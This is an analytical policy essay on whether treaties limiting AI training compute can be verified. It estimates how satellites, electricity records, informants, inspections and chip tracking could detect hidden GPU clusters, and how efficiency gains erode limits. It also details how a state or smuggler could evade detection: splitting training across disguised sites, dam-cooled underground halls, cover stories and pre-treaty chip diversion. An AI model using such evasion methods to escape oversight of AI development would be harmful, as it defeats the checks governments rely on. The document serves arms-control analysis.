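Rahman rates chip registries with location checks and rewards for informants as highly effective against a private group. The group's employees can leave and can earn money by reporting it. A private buyer in a market economy would also find it nearly impossible to conceal hardware worth $3.8 billion. However, a group that only wants to reach 10^24 FLOP needs two rooms, $1.6 million and perhaps one trusted technician, so MIRI's argument about staff is weak in that case.

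A state can put the equipment in barracks, telephone exchanges and universities, staff it with people who face prison for talking, and run the network it uses. Rahman therefore rates informant programs as weak against states, and chip registries as only moderately effective. Foreign intelligence agencies might still find the sites, and each extra site gives them another chance.

But a state has little reason to use hundreds of tiny sites. It could use eight sites with 1,000 H100e each, and each would look like a hospital or cold store in overhead images and in its electricity use. By Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency lost when training is split across eight sites, together they would do as much useful work as about 5,300 H100e in one place and would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two months.

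Business fiber lines could carry the traffic of such a network. For a model as large as V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, an update compressed 146-fold would be about 44 GB. If the sites exchanged updates once an hour, each would upload at about 100 Mbit/s and download at about 700 Mbit/s. Nobody has published a run like this, and Covenant-72B, the largest model trained with such compression, has about a twentieth as many parameters.

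Under the treaty, each of these eight sites would be illegal unless its owner registered it, but the rule wouldn't help anyone find it. Satellite imagery that reliably reveals 10,000 H100e in one building could miss all eight. The best remaining evidence would be the purchase of chips totaling 8,000 H100e, which would cost a few hundred million dollars.

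## Judging the threshold when the owner is hiding the cluster

Each of eight hidden 1,000-H100e sites could look like a hospital or a cold store, both from above and on its electricity bill. A searcher can try combining the two kinds of evidence, because fewer buildings should look odd in both. How much this helps depends on how many ordinary buildings the search covers, whether the same ones look odd in both, and what the owner does to avoid detection.

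### What a second test adds

Suppose someone has hidden a cluster of 100 H100e in one of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, and analysts use a program to look for it in satellite images. The program flags the right building 90% of the time and wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand, which would be remarkably good for a cluster whose cooling equipment looks like a shop's. It still produces about 5,900 false alarms, so the chance that any one flagged building holds the cluster is about 1 in 6,600.

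The analysts then check the electricity records of the flagged buildings, with a test that has the same error rates. About six ordinary buildings stay on the list, and the cluster stays on it with a probability of 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Inspectors would have about seven addresses to visit, each with a 12% chance of being the right one. The calculation is easiest in odds:

odds after the tests = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate) for each test

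The odds start at 1 to 5.9 million. Each test multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900, so two tests bring them to about 1 to 7.

This only works if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A building with a lot of cooling usually has a high, steady electricity load as well, because the same machines cause both. If the electricity test also flagged 10% of the satellite program's false positives, 590 would stay on the list and the chance at each address would be about 1 in 730. Koopmanschap and Barten call the two methods independent. That is reasonable for evasion, since a building that looks normal can still use too much power, but much less so for false alarms, since hospitals and cold stores would trigger both tests. A purchase record is a better second test, because few cold stores buy 64-port network switches.

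The example also assumes that a hidden cluster exists. If the analysts put the chance of that at only one in ten, the chance at each address would fall from 12% to about 1.4%.

Larger sites have far fewer look-alikes. Suppose a country has 2,000 sites that draw 10 MW or more around the clock, including data centers, smelters and paper mills, and one of them is a hidden cluster. The table repeats the calculation for this case, first with the same tests and then with much worse ones, keeping the hit rate at 90%.

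| | 100 H100e among 5.9 million buildings | 10 MW site among 2,000 | 10 MW site among 2,000, worse tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of each test | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| False alarms after the satellite test | 5,900 | 2 | 100 |
| Chance that a flagged site is the cluster | 1 in 6,600 | 31% | 1 in 112 |
| False alarms after both tests | 6 | 0.002 | 5 |
| Chance that a site flagged twice is the cluster | 12% | Over 99% | 14% |

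The last column is more realistic for large sites, because a smelter or an ordinary data center resembles a hidden cluster much more closely than a random shop does. Its tests are 50 times worse than those in the first column, yet inspectors get a list of about the same length. The figure of 2,000 is a guess and covers only sites that the grid operator knows about, so a cluster that draws its power inside a coal plant would never get onto the list.

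### What concealment does to the arithmetic

Hiding a cluster lowers the hit rate but leaves the false alarms unchanged. Suppose precautions cut each test's hit rate from 90% to 30%. If inspectors visit only the sites that both tests flag, their chance of finding the cluster falls from 81% to 9%. If they visit every site that either test flags, the chance is 51%, but the list gets much longer. With the worse tests in the table, it would have about 195 large sites, which an inspectorate could manage, but about 11,800 addresses for the cluster of 100 H100e.

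Koopmanschap and Barten give two reasons for combining satellite images with electricity records. Using both narrows the list of candidate sites, and one method may catch a site that evades the other. A searcher can't fully get both benefits, because narrowing the list means dropping sites that only one method has flagged.

Concealment also makes a search that finds nothing less informative. Suppose analysts initially see a 50% chance that a rival has a hidden site. If a search with an 81% chance of finding it comes back empty, they should lower their estimate to 16%. If the search had only a 9% chance, they should lower it only to 48%. For a government deciding whether to stay in an agreement, this loss of information may matter more than the number of false alarms.

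### Ratings by size and method

Koopmanschap and Barten rate three methods of physical search at four cluster sizes, with and without deliberate hiding.

| Method | Is the owner hiding the site? | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What the searcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Nobody's permission |
| | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails | |
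| Aircraft and drones | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Access to the airspace |
| | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails | |
| Electricity records | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | The utility's cooperation |
| | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails | |

They conclude that searchers could still find most clusters of 10,000 H100e whose owners weren't hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the owner is hiding the cluster, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

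The permissions column matters a great deal if the owner is a government. If that government refuses to cooperate, the searcher has only satellites and can't combine methods. If the owner is a smuggler in a country that wants to catch smugglers, the searcher can use all three methods.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure of 10,000 rests only on Clymer's small test of a satellite program. They argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not that it is impossible below it. The ratings for hidden sites have even less support. They reflect Koopmanschap and Barten's judgment rather than any test, and the two describe active concealment as under-investigated.

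### Underground sites and cover stories

Putting a cluster underground hides the building, but the heat still has to go somewhere. Ten thousand H100s need about 20 MW. To remove that much heat with air that warms by 10°C, the ventilation would have to move about 1,700 cubic meters a second. Even at 5 meters a second, the shafts would need a combined opening of more than 300 m², which would be hard to disguise. Water warming by the same amount would need a flow of only about half a cubic meter a second, so an underground site beside a river or the sea could be cooled through a pipe.

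Digging also leaves evidence. A hall of 2,000 m² with a 5-meter ceiling requires removing at least 10,000 cubic meters of rock, or about a thousand truckloads. An owner who already has a mine or a tunnel avoids most of this.

Existing industrial sites can help hide both the power a cluster uses and the heat it gives off. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has imagined a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam. A dam suits the purpose unusually well because the water that generates the power can also carry away the heat. Water that falls 100 meters through a 90% efficient turbine yields about 880 joules of electricity per kilogram, and absorbing that much heat warms the water by only about 0.2°C. The warming is the same for a cluster of any size that runs on the dam's own power, and a thermal satellite could hardly distinguish it from the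 river's normal variation. The dam would sell less electricity than its flow of water implied, but a dry year or a turbine under repair might also explain that.

The other common disguise is a cover purpose that explains what an observer can see. Beijing Military City is a large construction site visible in satellite images. Webster, who wrote *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, thinks the site is probably a hardened command center, but suggests it may partly or even mainly be cover for a campus of data centers devoted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but describes the review as preliminary and non-specialist.

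Webster adds that the Chinese Communist Party would try to hide any evidence if it were committed to such a program. That is true, but it makes the theory very hard to test. In the odds formula, evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. A wartime command bunker and a hidden cluster both need deep excavation, generators, cooling and guards, so seeing any of these barely changes the odds. Evidence of something a command center would not need, such as thousands of AI servers going to a military buyer, would change them a lot, but an image of the site is unlikely to provide it.

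### Informants, inspectors and sensors on the ground

An informant can name an address, so it hardly matters how many ordinary buildings a cluster could be hidden among. Even if nine out of ten tips were wrong, inspectors would make only ten visits on average for each cluster they found, whether it held 100 chips or 100,000. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to work well, since both have strong precedents and can cover chip production as well as data centers.

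Size still affects how many people could talk. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any year. A site with 200 such people would have about a 13% chance of staying secret for two years, and a site with ten would have about a 90% chance. The 0.5% rate is invented, and the real one would be lower in a country that imprisons informants, but small clusters would be more likely to stay secret whatever the rate.

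Investigators can also be alerted when a group of AI experts suddenly drops out of sight, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would track where AI researchers work for this reason. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made a similar inference in 1942, when he noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

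*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that spies may become more valuable as AI improves, because AI will make technical surveillance cheap for everyone while flooding it with noise and disinformation, and may also make electronic communications less secure. It acknowledges that AI could also help the other side predict where intelligence officers will meet their sources. The article is about espionage in general, and how well its argument applies to data centers is uncertain.

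Inspections are the most direct way to identify AI chips, because an inspector in the right room can read the labels. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which let one party demand a visit to a site it suspects. Without a lead, these inspections are not much use for finding small clusters. If inspectors visited 1,000 of the 180,000 American buildings with central chillers at random, they would have about a 4% chance of finding at least one of eight hidden sites of 1,000 H100e. The same number of visits would cover half of the 2,000 large sites in the earlier example.

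How much notice the owner gets is just as important. Thirteen H100 servers, which hold about 100 chips, weigh 1.7 tons and fit in one truck, so a crew could clear the room overnight. The oversized power supply and empty racks left behind would be suspicious but prove little. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, the servers alone weigh about 160 tons, and the cooling plant would take weeks to remove.

Investigators who can get near a site but not inside it can use acoustic and seismic sensors, or instruments that pick up electromagnetic emissions from the computers. Intelligence agencies call this geophysical measurement and signature intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than search for sites, because someone has to put the sensors nearby first. Only Scher and Thiergart's proposal includes it.

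Distance and walls greatly reduce the sound. One H100 server produces about 98 decibels at one meter, so 125 of them would produce about 119. In open air the noise would fall to about 79 decibels at 100 meters, and a thick concrete wall might take off another 45, leaving 34 decibels, about the level of a quiet library. The cooling fans outside would be much louder, but they would sound much like a hotel's.

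Seismic sensors are most useful for underground sites, where there is little to photograph. They can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, which distinguishes a working facility from an empty tunnel. But they can't easily tell a cluster's cooling from the ventilation of a command post, and an owner can mount the machines on dampers to reduce the vibration.

### Searching for buildings or tracking chips

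Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips, for four reasons. Distributed training lets many data centers work as one, so searching for a single big site may be the wrong approach. Covert data centers may be hard to find. Chips are more closely tied than buildings to AI work, which is what an agreement regulates. And few companies make chips, so inspectors can monitor the supply.

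Inspectors could track chips with low-tech methods by visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. This could start at once if governments let the inspectors in. A high-tech method would have new chips answer location checks, which would make the visits unnecessary. Both methods start from a known set of chips, based on either a count of existing chips or a record of what leaves the factory.

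That starting count is the weak point if a government is determined to cheat. A state that controls a chip factory can set aside some of the output before any inspector arrives and leave chips it already has off its declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that researchers should concentrate on detection, even though it is the part most likely to fail, because progress may be easier elsewhere.

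Baker and colleagues prefer to combine several checks. They describe six layers, some built into the chips, some in separate devices attached to them, and some that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. If each of six independent layers had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 88% of the time. But a monitoring device can't report on a chip it isn't attached to, so detecting an undeclared cluster depends mostly on the layers that rely on people. Three of those at 30% each would catch about two-thirds of violations. An owner who could defeat several layers at once, for example by moving the whole project to a closed military base, would reduce that further.

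### Diverting chips before an agreement starts

The most specific public estimate of how much compute a government could hide concerns a state that prepares in advance. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and check on each other. *AI 2040* recommends this course rather than predicting it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on July 9 that the plan would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

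A supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins one year before the deal. It estimates that, if both sides carry out their plans competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

One of the authors put the world's total in the scenario at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the percentages correspond to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e. At the roughly 0.5 kW of facility power per H100e that Nvidia's Rubin systems need, the hidden chips would draw between 100 MW and 1,400 MW. Even the low end is 20 times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect a cluster whose owner isn't hiding it.

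The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. The scenario gives its covert project 500,000 H100e, which could be spread over 25 sites of 10 MW each. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a demanding standard, since the United States might have flagged several of those sites and still be unable to prove to anyone else what was in them.

Much depends on what "competent" means. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals roughly 1.3% to 7% of the world's compute at the time. The low end of that range is about the same as the high end of the supplement's. Enforcement would presumably be far stricter under a deal that both governments wanted, and the diverters would have only a year. But the smugglers were private businesses, and a state could do more. The scenario's team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially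 uncertain.

Other accounts of the plan sound more reassuring because they give the share of chips that governments could find. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mainly from the obvious large sites and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. One percent of 200 million H100e is still 2 million. Epoch AI could trace only 78% of chips to an owner from public information, so the higher figures depend on governments getting records that outsiders don't have.

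According to the plan, a hidden 1.5% would not be enough. Astral Codex Ten reports that a covert project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. According to one of the scenario's writers, this is because compute drives much of the progress in AI, and the covert project would have 500,000 H100e against about 100 million H100e doing AI research in the open, a ratio of 1 to 200.

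Readers objected that the plan also makes AI research public, so the covert project could copy better algorithms without having to develop them. The same author replied that reducing this leak is a main reason the plan relies on adding compute, with much less progress in algorithms. The reply is fair, but the estimate of a decade then depends on governments' ability to slow down research as well as to find chips.

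A hidden cluster could also be a concern without giving its owner a decisive advantage. At 35% of peak speed, 500,000 H100e would deliver 10^27 FLOP in about ten weeks, matching the highest training limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

### Proposed limits and what searches can find

Four of the eight proposals set numerical limits. They are MIRI's draft treaty and three proposals from 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. It converts limits on speed into chip counts at 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e, and the last column assumes 35% utilization.

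| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Clusters banned above | Training runs banned above | Smallest cluster that could break the training ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100e | No limit given | 10^24 FLOP | 90 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No limit given | No limit given | 10^25 FLOP | 900 H100e |
| Miotti and colleagues | 100 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 10^27 FLOP | 90,000 H100e |
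| Aguirre | 1,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 10^27 FLOP | 90,000 H100e |

Overhead searches could check the bans proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre reasonably well, as long as the owner keeps the cluster in one place and doesn't hide it. A hidden cluster of 90,000 H100e is near the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out. A search for buildings can't detect clusters at any of the thresholds where monitoring or licensing would start.

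MIRI's training ban is the hardest to check by searching, since a cluster of 90 H100e running for a year could break it. The draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to adjust an existing model, but fine-tuning V4-Pro on a billion tokens would take only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, one three-hundredth of that limit.

Low limits still have some use. A limit of 10^24 FLOP makes any large training run illegal well before it produces a frontier model, and a big cluster that breaks the limit still has the physical signs of a big cluster. The low limit also gives a government grounds to act on a tip about a small site. But enforcing it against small clusters requires evidence that doesn't weaken as clusters shrink, mainly chip records and human sources.

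Tracing new chips would mean counting them at the factory and checking their location afterwards. Tracing chips already sold means searching records. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used corporate records to map the ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. This method works well for finding companies but is much slower for finding the rooms where the chips are kept. Even a thorough tracing effort may leave about a million chips without a known owner, enough to fill about 60,000 rooms with 16 chips each.

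Scher and Thiergart also suggest a way to monitor small sites that owners declare. Inspectors could restrict the data flowing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the chips could answer users' questions but not efficiently join a larger training run. This would require site access and only small changes to existing technology, and it would reduce the number of legal server rooms that an evader could secretly combine.

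MIRI's draft treaty is the only one of the eight proposals that would move AI chips into monitored sites. Under that rule, keeping more than 16 H100e in an unregistered room would break the agreement whatever the chips were computing, so a report from an electrician or a landlord would give inspectors all the evidence they needed.

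## How the threshold moves as chips and algorithms improve

A search that can find a 10 MW site in 2026 will probably still find one in 2031, because the site will give off just as much heat. But a site slightly too small to find will be able to do far more by then, because new chips do more computation with the same electricity and better algorithms need less computation to produce a model of a given ability. A search method that is adequate today can therefore become inadequate even if it still finds sites of the same size.

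The time an undetected site needs to train a model depends on the power it can draw without being found, the compute each megawatt provides, and the compute the model needs.

Days to train = compute needed ÷ (megawatts × H100e per megawatt × 3 × 10^19 FLOP)

The last number is the compute one H100e delivers in a day at 35% of its peak speed. A 10 MW site full of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 7,900 H100e, so it could pre-train a model like V4-Pro in about 41 days. The calculations below follow Koopmanschap and Barten in using 10 MW as the search limit, although the actual limit could well be lower for a site in plain view and higher for a hidden one.

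### More compute from the same megawatts

Google's site in Omaha shows how much compute can differ between similar buildings. Epoch AI expects it to have five buildings by mid-2028, each with about 79 MW of IT power. The table assumes that Google doesn't replace the chips in the older buildings.

| Building | Start of operation | H100e in the building | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
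| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

The fifth building would hold ten times as much compute as the first and need about the same cooling. Epoch AI projects that the whole site will grow from 199,000 H100e on 237 MW to 904,000 H100e on 395 MW, a 4.5-fold increase in compute for two-thirds more power.

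Between the first and third buildings, H100e per megawatt grew about 1.6-fold a year. The projected growth from 2026 to 2028 is 1.9-fold a year, but Google had not started building either of the projected buildings as of May 2026, and their figures depend on how Epoch AI expects future chips to perform. Nvidia's chips have improved more slowly and less evenly. A megawatt of facility power supports about 490 H100s, 790 H100e of B300s, or 2,000 H100e of the new Rubin chips. This is a fourfold gain in about four years, or 1.4-fold a year, and most of it came with Rubin.

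The compute that fits in 10 MW grows about tenfold in five years at 1.6-fold a year, and about fivefold at 1.4-fold. Starting from B300s and growing at the middle rate, 10 MW would hold about 83,000 H100e by the end of 2031, which is most of what Colossus 1 had when it became the world's largest AI site. A limit stated in chips therefore goes out of date quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100e, but 10 MW of Rubin chips would provide about 20,000 H100e.

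An owner of diverted chips doesn't necessarily get the newest ones. The recent Chinese cases involve Blackwell chips, and an owner who diverted chips before an agreement began tracking new ones would be limited to the chips they already had. Their hardware would stop improving, and only the algorithms would keep getting better.

### Less compute for the same ability

Up to 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell roughly threefold a year. Recent evidence suggests it has been falling faster since, though nobody has a clean measurement.

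In the research update *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI developer Magic reports matching V4-Pro's base model (the model after pre-training) using about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 50 times fewer than DeepSeek used. Magic puts the cost at about $0.5 million. A cluster of 1,000 H100e could do this training in a week. A room with 16 H100e, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered, would need about 13 months, compared with 55 years using DeepSeek's method.

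Magic's result compares two developers' methods in the same year, so it isn't an annual rate. It shows how far ordinary practice lags behind the best. If other developers took three years to catch up, their compute needs would fall nearly fourfold a year, and if they took two years, about sevenfold. A smuggler who doesn't know the method saves no compute, so the secrecy of training methods affects what a hidden cluster can do.

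Leading companies are rumored to be improving their algorithms' efficiency tenfold a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they calculate this by estimating how much compute last year's algorithms would have needed to match a new model, then dividing by the compute they actually used. In Davidson's invented example, the new model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the old algorithms would have needed 10^26, a gain of about threefold.

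This method can overstate the gain for a small cluster, because many improvements work best at large scale. Davidson gives the example of a mixture of experts that saves only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but works four times as well as the older design at 10^25. If the company in the example had tested its new algorithms with last year's 10^25 FLOP, it might have found a gain of 2.5 instead of 3. The lower figure is more relevant here because the owner of a hidden cluster wants to reach an existing level of ability with less compute than the original developer used.

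There is also evidence that progress has sped up. METR, an organization that tests AI models, investigated Anthropic and found that the capabilities of the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Progress depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must account for all the acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithmic gains would then have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If the old rate was threefold a year, growth 2.5 times as fast would be about 16-fold a year (3^2.5). That number depends heavily on the assumptions, but it makes tenfold a year a reasonable high estimate.

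### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the longest public record of a leading developer's pre-training, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to have a shared measure on which to base safety limits, and chose log-perplexity, also called pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

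Log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

By OpenAI's figures, as summarized in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability these models gave the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

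*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

This does not show that compute needs are falling seven times as fast. A developer can lower the loss by training with more compute or by using better algorithms, and only better algorithms help the owner of a small cluster. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, so it does not separate the two. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants to see the same data plotted against training FLOP. Someone estimating what a hidden cluster could train would need that plot.

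The kink in February may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then released two years of research at once, along with several increases in compute. If the improvement from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 is spread over the roughly three and a half years between them, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, twice the old slope but about a quarter of the new one.

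The data have other weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the scores, and that the test set is small. Broader capability indexes don't show the same break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in December that this mismatch could be because models differ in how well they use additional output.

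The loss also leaves out progress from post-training, which is especially useful to a small cluster. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a much better model released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. An owner who downloads a base model and copies these improvements could get a more capable model without pre-training anything.

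### When a leading model of 2026 comes within reach

Together, the two trends give a rough date for when a hidden site could train a model as strong as the leading models of 2026. Those models take less compute to train than people often assume. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less.

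A 10^26 FLOP training run completed in 90 days would take about 37,000 H100e. Supplying that compute with B300s would take about 47 MW, well above the 10 MW limit. The table shows how the power needed would fall. The low case assumes that compute needs fall threefold a year and the high case tenfold, and both assume that compute per megawatt grows 1.6-fold a year. The last column assumes that compute needs fall threefold a year but the owner can't get newer chips.

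| December | Low case | High case | Low case without new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 47 MW | 47 MW | 47 MW |
| 2027 | 10 MW | 3 MW | 16 MW |
| 2028 | 2 MW | 180 kW | 5 MW |
| 2029 | 420 kW | 11 kW | 1.7 MW |
| 2030 | 90 kW | Under 1 kW | 580 kW |

The site's power draw drops below 10 MW in mid-2027 in the high case, at the end of 2027 in the low case, and in spring 2028 if the owner has no new chips. By the end of 2028, in the low case, it falls to 2 MW, which would look like the power draw of a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

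The later entries in the high column shouldn't be taken literally. A large model wouldn't fit in the memory of the single chip that 1 kW can support, and gains measured on big clusters would shrink long before clusters got that small. The low case is more believable beyond the first two years.

Errors in the starting point could move the dates in either direction. McCandlish's figure is an upper limit. If a leading model took only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a 10 MW site could already match that amount in about four months. But the figure reflects Anthropic's algorithms, which outsiders don't have. If an outsider needs two years to learn equivalent methods, the dates would be roughly two years later. The owner would also need compute for experiments before the final run.

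The same arithmetic works for stronger models. Each tenfold increase in the compute a model needs today delays the date by about 18 months in the low case, 10 months in the high case and 25 months without new chips.

More people could also afford such a project. At about $35 million per 1,000 H100e, the hardware for a 90-day run costs $1.3 billion in 2026. In the low case, that cost falls to about $140 million by the end of 2028 and $16 million by the end of 2030, even if chip prices don't change. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive because inspectors would have to worry about many more possible violators.

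### What better searches and stricter rules can do

Satellites and image-analysis software will improve too. Halving the smallest size that a search can find, from 10 MW to 5 MW, would offset about five months of progress in the low case, three months in the high case, and eight months if the owner can't get new chips. Reducing it to 2 MW would offset about a year in the low case, but it would be far harder than reaching 5 MW because sharper images don't help much when a site has the same chillers as an ordinary building.

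Keeping new chips from the owner gains more time as the years pass. By the end of 2030, an owner limited to old chips would need about 6.5 times as much power as one with new chips, and would be that much easier to find.

Governments can also lower the legal limit on training compute. In the low case, training a model as strong as the leading models of 2026 would take less than 10^25 FLOP by early 2029 and less than 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, by early 2031. In the high case, it would fall below those levels by the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Two of the other proposals, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, ban only training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Those bans would already have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026, although both proposals require a license above 10^25.

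Lowering the limit every year would keep the rule relevant, but it would also bring more lawful users under inspection and make violations harder to find. Scher and Thiergart expected that inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small data centers. They also thought future agreements might need to cover post-training and running models, which a limit on pre-training compute doesn't address.

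A limit on ability wouldn't go out of date in the same way. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can monitor and understand their models well enough. Kaplan is open to shared measures but sees several drawbacks in using loss alone. For finding diverted compute, the larger drawback is that these limits require testing the model, and an inspector can't test a model they don't know exists.

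Such a limit could still help indirectly, because if the leading developers slowed down, they would produce fewer new methods for others to copy. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that restrictions such as research bans could slow the fall in the compute needed, but do not say by how much.

### Falling behind the leaders, and being dangerous anyway

A hidden cluster may become more capable every year and still fall further behind everyone else. A 10 MW site has about 7 MW of computers, roughly 1/145 as much as the largest known site in November 2026. Better chips don't close this gap, because the large site can install them too. If the largest site's power kept doubling every seven months, the ratio would be about 1/1,500 two years later.

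A secret model several years behind the public ones gives its owner little advantage in a contest between states, which reassures those who think relative ability matters most. The AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead depends on this kind of comparison.

The ratio of megawatts overstates the gap in training, however. At roughly 1 kW of IT power per H100e, the largest site could perform 10^26 FLOP in three or four days, but developers use most of their capacity for other things, such as experiments and serving customers. The experiments matter in the long run. Cotra's simple model treats compute for testing ideas as about as important as researchers' labor, so an owner with a small cluster would mostly have to copy better algorithms instead of discovering them.

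The other side of the dispute holds that some abilities are dangerous no matter how capable other models are. If a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, a better model elsewhere would not make it safe. MIRI's concern doesn't depend on relative capability either, because a superhuman system that nobody can control would be a threat regardless of who built it.

The relative view depends heavily on whether stronger AI in other hands can protect people. In computer security it plausibly can, since defenders with better models could find and fix weaknesses first, if everyone installs the fixes. It is much less clear that defenders could develop and distribute a vaccine in time. The relative view is therefore stronger for military competition and some cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

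The absolute view depends on identifying the dangerous level of ability in advance, which is hard. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. But Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A government that set a compute limit to prevent a particular ability would be guessing, and could learn that the limit was too high only after somebody had trained a model with that ability.

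The AI Futures Project wants a "trustless" agreement between the United States and China, meaning one that works even if each side expects the other to cheat. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that such agreements become impossible once training is cheap enough for somebody to build a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks modest measures could slow this trend, but stopping it might take authoritarian-looking controls or a general economic slowdown. He therefore wants the two countries to get what they need from the agreement within a few decades.

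The plan's timetable of a few decades looks optimistic unless research slows sharply. Suppose a dangerous AI would take 1,000 times as much compute as a leading model of 2026, or 10^29 FLOP. Under the table's assumptions, training it in 90 days would require only 10 MW by the end of 2029 in the high case, by spring 2032 in the low case and by summer 2034 without new chips. If inspectors kept new chips out of hidden sites and compute needs fell only 1.5-fold a year, the date would move to about 2047. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress, so its timetable depends on how well that works.

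"Impossible" may also be too strong for the years just after university-scale hardware becomes sufficient. Tracking new chips works at any cluster size, and if governments tracked every one, hidden supercomputers would have to be built from old stock, which would shrink as chips failed. But Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers only specialized AI chips and not consumer graphics cards. They expect better hardware and training over slow connections to let more of the work run on those cards, which gamers already own in large numbers and which are not in any registry.
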